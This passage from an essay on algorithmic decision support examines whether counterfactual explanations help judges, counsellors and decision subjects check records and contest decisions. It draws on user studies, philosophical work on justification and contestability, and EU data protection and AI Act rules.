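Most of this survey evidence comes from people in the position of an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Even for applicants, a counterfactual that looks feasible can be poor advice. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked participants to act as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships, and to choose courses that would get each student accepted as soon as possible. Participants saw either a counterfactual or a set of reason codes, which list the features that mattered most without giving a target. The model that produced the explanations had no information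 about the course timetable.

Under the researchers' acceptance rule, one level in a student's first, second, third and fourth skills was worth 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively, and each course raised one skill by one level. For a hypothetical student who is 1.7 points short, a counterfactual might recommend two courses in the first skill and one in the third, which add 2 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9 points. If the first skill's courses run only in semesters one and three, this plan would take three semesters. One course in the first skill and two in the second would also be enough, at 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 points, and might take only two semesters.

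Counterfactuals and reason codes led to acceptance about equally often, but acceptance came later with counterfactuals when the timetable didn't suit the explanation. In another experiment, showing two counterfactuals instead of one raised the acceptance rate above that for reason codes, but acceptance still came later when the timetable was unfavourable. Participants with counterfactuals mostly concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often considered speed as well. A counterfactual seems to narrow people's attention to one route, and it might also narrow a judge's attention to one entry.

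A judge has no use for a route to acceptance, and needs something to check or question now. Some features from the employment service show the difference:

| Feature | What the jobseeker could do | What the counsellor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Aged over 56 | Nothing | Do employers in this trade mind? |
| Left the last job by mutual agreement | Dispute the entry if it is wrong | Did she really agree, or did the employer push her out? |
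| Little job training | Take a course | Has the record missed a course? |

The employment counsellors' position differed somewhat from a judge's because their service also offers training. A counsellor can use a counterfactual about training both to check the record and to plan what to do next. The child welfare screeners who asked for what-if explanations had a similar interest.

### Whether people examine what seems relevant

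People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In the experiment on drinking and driving, people rated counterfactuals as more satisfying than causal statements (27.8 points versus 22.8), but didn't predict the app significantly better with them. Warren and colleagues worry that some explanations make people feel better about a system without giving them insight into it. In the internship experiments, participants always liked reason codes least, yet reason codes did at least as well as single counterfactuals. None of these experiments measured whether people went back to the facts of a case.

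The think-aloud comments are better evidence about attention. When participants had a strong view that matched the AI's prediction, they decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation. When they were unsure, they studied the explanation more closely but tended to follow the AI if they found nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues also noticed that highlighted words could disrupt people's own reading of a biography. One participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading more of the text.

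If this holds for professionals, a change that seems obviously relevant may get less examination than a surprising one. Most judges expect a missed hearing to count. A judge who reads that it was decisive may agree and feel more confident in the recommendation, even if the missed hearing was someone else's. A change that seems absurd, such as removing a jobseeker's college degree, is more likely to be challenged, but the counsellor will probably question the model rather than the degree, which may be genuine and which they have no particular reason to doubt.

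Designers could respond by adding specific questions to the counterfactual. Next to "without the missed hearing, the recommendation would be release", they could ask whether the court's log confirms the absence and whether the defendant received the notice. These questions direct the judge to the record even when the feature seems unremarkable. To test this fairly, researchers would also need to give the questions to judges who see no counterfactual.

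## Philosophical and legal arguments on explanation and justification

A judge who asks about a missed court date may learn that the defendant was in hospital that day. The record is still accurate, and it is still true that the score would be lower without the missed date. Neither fact settles whether the missed date should count against the defendant. A counterfactual can't answer that question of justification, though it may help someone raise it. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a 2025 ruling suggests that something very like a counterfactual can satisfy that right. Separate rules cover people who decide with a tool's help, and the main ones don't apply until December 2027.

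### Reasons for the score, for trusting it and for the decision

The statement "The score would be lower without the missed court date" gives a reason for the score. It concerns only the tool, and would be just as true if the developers had chosen the points at random.

Reasons to trust the score must come from what real defendants do. Suppose that 30% of released defendants with one missed date miss another, compared with 15% of those with none. The developers were right to add points for a missed date. But suppose also that a fifth of the defendants with one missed date missed it because of a hospital stay or similar emergency, and that only 15% of them miss another. The risk for the rest is (0.30 − 0.2 × 0.15) / 0.8 ≈ 34%. The 30% figure is correct on average but double the true risk for the defendant who was in hospital.

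In a variant of the example, people who missed a court date because of illness do miss another 30% of the time, perhaps because many are chronically ill. The score is then accurate for this defendant too. But the judge still needs a reason for the decision, and may think it wrong to detain someone for being ill when the court could arrange transport or a video hearing.

| | Example | What could defeat it |
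|---|---|---|
| Reason for the score | The missed date added a point | Running the tool without the date and getting the same score |
| Reason to trust the score | Defendants who miss one date often miss another | Data on later hearings, or a fact that makes this defendant different |
| Reason for the decision | This defendant needs closer supervision to come to court | A less harsh measure that would work, or a legal bar |

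A counterfactual belongs in the top row. People who want it to prompt re-examination hope it will lead the judge to the other two rows.

### What a justification has to contain

Writers use "justification" in different senses. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) use it to mean reasons to trust a prediction. Their system draws on domain knowledge to give people without technical training reasons to believe or doubt a prediction, and need not describe how the model computed it. In their experiment, these justifications helped people judge whether predictions were accurate. Such justifications are closer to what a judge needs than counterfactuals are, but a credible prediction can still be a poor reason to detain someone.

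According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Henin and Le Métayer argue that explanations and justifications differ in kind, and that algorithmic decision systems need to be justifiable and contestable, not just explainable, to be legitimate. *Record Sufficiency* adopts a similar distinction from Tajouri and colleagues, in which an explanation describes how a decision came about and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable.

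The same paper compares a good decision record to the philosopher Toulmin's layout of an argument. In that layout, someone makes a claim and offers data for it. A "warrant" is the rule that lets them infer the claim from the data, and "backing" supports the warrant. There may also be a "rebuttal", a condition under which the claim fails. In the hospital case, the claim is that the defendant needs closer supervision, and the missed date is part of the data. The warrant is a rule that people who miss dates need more supervision, and the hospital stay is a rebuttal.

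A counterfactual identifies a piece of data without which the tool would not have made its recommendation, though it contains no warrant or backing. It therefore shows where a rebuttal would be most effective, and a judge with ten minutes for a case could reasonably start with that piece of data.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021), in *Transparency as Design Publicity*, base the justification of decisions on publicly stated goals and rules. They criticise counterfactual explanations for simplifying the model and possibly misleading the public about its normative features. They would rather have the institution publish what the algorithm is for, how well it achieves this, and the evidence. Drawing on Rawls's idea of procedural justice, they argue that every resulting decision is justified, even one based on a wrong prediction, if the goals are justifiable, the algorithm meets them to a justifiable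 degree, and the institution applies it consistently.

This is a reasonable standard for a lender with thousands of applications, where case-by-case exceptions invite favouritism. It is harder to accept in a courtroom. On a strict reading, the defendant who missed a court date while in hospital could not object to being treated as a 30% risk, as long as everyone else with a missed date was treated the same way. Yet much of the purpose of a bail hearing is to consider circumstances that a general rule leaves out. The position works better if the published rules include a procedure for exceptions, though someone must still identify the cases that qualify.

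Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also apply "justification" to the use of a model on a whole population. They divide it into an epistemic part, which rests on the model's track record, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy. Developers and institutions have to supply both, because ordinary people can't audit a model. They acknowledge an opposing view, which they attribute to Dishaw, that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. Dishaw's view seems right for judges, who need reasons in the case at hand even when a tool has an excellent track record.

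Decision-makers and decision subjects may disagree about which justification is useful, according to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. A validation study may satisfy a court administrator, while the defendant wants to know why a night in intensive care counts as failing to appear.

### What a counterfactual takes for granted

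Barocas and colleagues list several assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. Some are about features: that a change in a feature corresponds to something definite in the world, that the training data alone can put features on a common scale, and that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. The others are that the model is stable, gives a yes/no result, and never gives a worse result because a favourable feature increased.

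They were concerned with applicants, who get bad advice when an assumption fails. For a judge, the first problem is that the same change to a feature can correspond to different events. "Without the missed court date" could mean that the defendant attended, that the court never scheduled the hearing, or that a clerk excused the absence after seeing a hospital letter. The tool gives the same score in each case. To a judge, however, attending shows some reliability, an unscheduled hearing shows nothing about it, and an excused absence is the possibility worth asking about.

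Barocas and colleagues also point out the paradox that explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, yet whoever writes them has to decide for those people which changes are worth mentioning. The same problem arises when the reader is a judge, whose independence matters for different reasons.

### The ability to contest a decision

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases that right on informed self-advocacy, roughly people's ability to stand up for their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. One of its cases is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs based on personality tests. Without knowing that the tests mattered, he couldn't have argued that they were irrelevant to the work.

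Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual would give someone like Behm what he needs. They call a decision contestable if the person affected gets enough information to support a demand that the institution withdraw, review or correct it. They contrast contestability with *recourse*, which helps the person get a better result next time. Recourse assumes a cooperative relationship and an unproblematic decision, while contestability assumes an adversarial relationship in which the institution may prefer that nobody finds the error.

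Huang and Grote also distinguish information strong enough to trigger a review from information strong enough to overturn the decision. They adopt the weaker standard, a serious possibility of error. Re-examination also needs only this weaker standard. For example, a judge can ask for the file on a missed hearing without yet believing that the entry is wrong.

For simplicity, they assume that no human takes part in the decision. If a judge were involved, a defendant would also need to know how the judge used the recommendation, because a judge can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one. Their conclusions about what counterfactuals reveal would still apply, because these conclusions are about the model.

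### Which features should count

Counterfactual explanations are most useful for exposing the use of a forbidden feature. If a rejected applicant learns that a white applicant with the same record would have got an interview, that may be enough to demand a review. Huang and Grote argue that this holds even if race was not the main reason for the rejection and a smaller change would also have reversed it. In their example, the smallest change that would have helped an applicant named Kenji was one more year of experience, but being white would also have been enough. On their view, he should be able to demand a review because of the counterfactual about race.

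Forbidden features tend to be hard to change, so software built for recourse leaves them out. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely be useful both for seeking recourse and for challenging the decision.

The forbidden features also have to be tested in combination. A model might reject a black woman whom it would still have rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. Three yes/no features give seven combinations of changes to test, and five give 31.

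Behm's case is harder because personality tests are not forbidden in themselves. He would also have had to show that his score reflected his illness, and that the illness was irrelevant to the job. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported this. Another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such reports, so the same explanation could support one person's challenge and not another's.

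Counterfactual explanations can fail to reveal some kinds of unfairness. If a tool doesn't use race, changing the defendant's race never changes the score. But Huang and Grote note that other features can stand in for race, as postcodes do in segregated cities, and that predictions from criminal history penalise people from heavily policed communities. A judge who sees that race makes no difference to the score might wrongly conclude that the tool is racially fair. A counterfactual that removed an earlier arrest would be more useful, but the judge would still need to know something about local policing to understand how the arrest bears on fairness.

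A counterfactual doesn't show which features are forbidden, irrelevant or fair to use. Legislatures and courts have largely decided this for race but not for age, at least in pretrial tools, which commonly add points for youth. Someone might defend this practice because young defendants are rearrested more often, or object that it punishes people for something they can't help. A judge who learns that a 22-year-old's label depends on age has a reason to consider whether that is fair, and might reasonably decide either way.

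### Exceptions and errors

A model can also use a legitimate feature and still be wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as high risk for chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be high risk if he ate meat. The underlying pattern is sound, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual reason for the prediction doesn't apply to him.

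The hospital stay works in the same way. The counterfactual identifies the pattern, and a fact outside the model shows why the pattern fails. Yaojun has to know about iron, anaemia and thalassemia to make the connection, which Huang and Grote consider a lot to expect of a layperson. It is less to expect of a doctor, and a judge needs no special training to see why a hospital stay matters. This supports showing counterfactuals to decision-makers, though they usually lack the personal fact, which the patient or defendant has.

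Huang and Grote are least hopeful that explanations will expose errors in the record. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank explains that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, and she knows hers is already lower, she will spot the mistake. But errors are more or less random, so the explanation may well mention only other entries. If one of ten entries is incorrect and the explanation names two, there is a 20% chance that it names the incorrect one. The bank could simply ask her to confirm all ten.

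This seriously challenges the idea of using counterfactuals to guide checking. The earlier calculation favoured checking only decisive entries because each check took effort. Aisha knows her own finances, so checks take her almost no effort, and a full list of entries is better than a hint about which to check. A judge can't confirm a missed hearing from memory, but could have a clerk or lawyer go through the nine features of the Public Safety Assessment with the defendant. Counterfactuals would then be most useful for the remaining cases, such as entries that the defendant disputes and the court must spend time investigating, or models with hundreds of features.

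Aisha's example also shows that the same sentence can reveal an error to one reader but not to another. A judge who reads that a label depends on a missed hearing in March sees only an entry in a report, but the defendant may know that he was in court that day.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion with a different argument. It sets out four levels at which someone might contest a decision. At the highest level, the decision is wrong about the person's actual outcome. At the second, it differs from what the person's features warrant. The two lowest levels concern errors in how the model treats nearby cases. The paper argues that explanations, even combined with human intuition, reach only these lowest two. For example, a counterfactual might show that a defendant would have had a lower risk score with more juvenile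 offences. The model is then wrong somewhere near this case, but the defendant's own score could still be right.

The paper recommends other evidence for reaching the higher levels, such as *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when several equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. If half of them rate a defendant "high risk" and half don't, the label depends a lot on the developers' arbitrary choice of model. A judge could use that information without imagining a different defendant.

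### Letting people ask the model repeatedly

Since no procedure can pick the right counterfactual for everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects choose. A person could test several changes to the model's inputs, one at a time, and see whether each would have altered the result. Behm, for example, could have tested his personality score and then his race. This would also make it harder for an institution to show only the counterfactuals that suit it.

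The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote suggest that people with only a few questions could start with the most plausible suspicion or spread the questions over different kinds of feature. Many people wouldn't know what to suspect. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows their own habits but not which one is relevant. They therefore want caseworkers to help, much as a doctor helps a patient by asking the right questions. They also suggest extending model cards, short documents about a model's performance, to list the features the model relies on most.

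They admit that this would be expensive, that it might expose business secrets, and that privileged people would be better placed to game the model. They argue that the main alternatives, such as having independent bodies certify models as safe, give the individual no role.

In criminal courts, defence lawyers could take on the caseworker's role. They know the client's history, have a motive to find the weak point in a recommendation, and can bring the hospital letter to the hearing. A lawyer could use the tool to check how the missed date affects the recommendation, then tell the judge that the recommendation depends on it and why it shouldn't count. Nobody appears to have tested this. The child welfare screeners who had a what-if tool seldom found it helpful, but they were under time pressure and had no client to defend.

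### Whether the judges were right to set counterfactuals aside

The judges in the think-aloud study dismissed the counterfactuals once they understood that the changes were hypothetical. There is a good case for doing so, because a judge has to decide on the evidence about the actual defendant, and imagining that the hearing had gone differently adds nothing to that evidence. A change of label also doesn't show that the tool is faulty, since any tool with a cutoff will switch labels for people near the cutoff.

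The argument against the judges starts from the fact that they were weighing advice. When an expert witness gives an opinion, lawyers may ask whether it would change if some fact were different. The answer isn't a fact about the defendant either, but it helps the court decide how much weight to give the opinion. If a psychiatrist's opinion depends on one disputed incident, the court will want to know more about that incident. A counterfactual provides the same sort of information about a tool's risk score.

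A counterfactual explanation can also keep a judge from counting the same fact twice. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing the next hearing, or odds of 1 to 4, before considering that the defendant missed an earlier court date. The missed date doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a risk of 33%. The judge then sees the tool's "high risk" label, treats it as an independent second opinion, and doubles the odds again to 1 to 1, or 50%. But if the judge has already considered everything the tool uses, and the label depends on the missed date, the label adds almost no new evidence about the defendant, and the estimate should stay near 33%. A judge who detains defendants above 40% would detain this one because of the double counting, which a counterfactual that names the missed date could prevent.

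A counterfactual's relevance thus depends on whether the judge gives the recommendation any weight. Information about the tool is useless to a judge who ignores the recommendation, and several of the eight judges said they cared more about the features. But the Utah trial found that seeing the tool's report changed judges' decisions, so a judge who feels unaffected by the advice could be mistaken. The judges were right that a hypothetical change was no reason to treat the defendant differently, but they were probably too quick to conclude that it had no bearing on how far to trust the tool.

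### Explanations under European data protection law

The strongest legal rules on such explanations are European, so they don't bind the American judges in the study. They also deal mainly with what institutions owe to the people they make decisions about.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and authorisation by law. When an institution relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

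The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a woman a contract at €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked the CJEU how much more information she was entitled to.

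The CJEU held that she has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The right's main purpose is to let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result.

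That passage comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but it only describes a finding the Vienna court could make, "inter alia", and doesn't require anyone to provide a counterfactual. Its reference to "the extent to which" a variation matters also suggests that an explanation needs more than one convenient example. Elsewhere the ruling requires that the person can understand which of their data the institution used. If the model also used the person's age and address, telling them only that a higher income would have changed the result wouldn't meet that requirement.

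The ruling also distinguishes the right to an explanation from the right to check one's data. The second right comes from another part of Article 15, which gives people access to their data. Huang and Grote's advice for Aisha fits this distinction, because she needs to see her file more than she needs an explanation. If a company claims that its explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

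The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to exclude cases in which a person makes the final decision. An earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA*, narrowed that exclusion. According to Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. A loan officer who approves whatever the score suggests therefore doesn't take the applicant outside Article 22, though one who examines each case thoroughly might. If courts extend this reasoning beyond credit, a person's right to an explanation could depend on how closely the decision-maker scrutinises the score, and institutions rarely measure that.

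Legislators may still change these articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the amendments, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. As of December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 remain in force unchanged. Criminal courts and police largely follow a separate data protection directive.

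### Duties to decision subjects and duties about overseers

The EU's AI Act covers both groups of people, in different articles that apply from different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed much of the Act.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The institution that controls the data | Meaningful information for the subject of an automated decision | 2018 |
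| GDPR Article 22 | The same institution | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | An explanation for the person affected | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system's provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | 2 December 2027 |

The date for Article 14 applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

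Article 86 covers decisions an organisation makes based on a listed system's output, so it also applies when a person makes the decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

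Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires more than a counterfactual. "You would have got the loan with a higher income" describes the system's output, but the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the part that output played and the "main elements" of the decision, including what else the loan officer considered. An officer who has to give that explanation may have more reason to think about the case beforehand. But the main elements needn't include a justification, so an organisation might satisfy the article by listing the facts it considered without defending their use.

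It is unclear how far people can currently use Article 86. It has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also limits how the Act applies to systems already on the market before that date. The Act covers their operators only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The wording of this limit could be read to restrict Article 86 as well.

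Under the Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk. The Act's definition of AI may be more likely to exclude simple tools, because it requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs. A points table that a clerk can add up by hand might not meet this definition, although a neural network trained on the same records would.

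Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to requiring scrutiny. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Another article, also postponed, requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider could offer counterfactuals to help overseers interpret the output, but it would have to take into account that all eight judges in the think-aloud study misread them.

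These provisions require that overseers be able to question a recommendation, but they don't require a loan officer to open a payslip or a judge to ask why a defendant missed a hearing. They also don't give the overseer a right to the explanation that the decision subject receives. An applicant could learn months later that the refusal depended on one entry in the file, even though the officer who signed the refusal never knew this.
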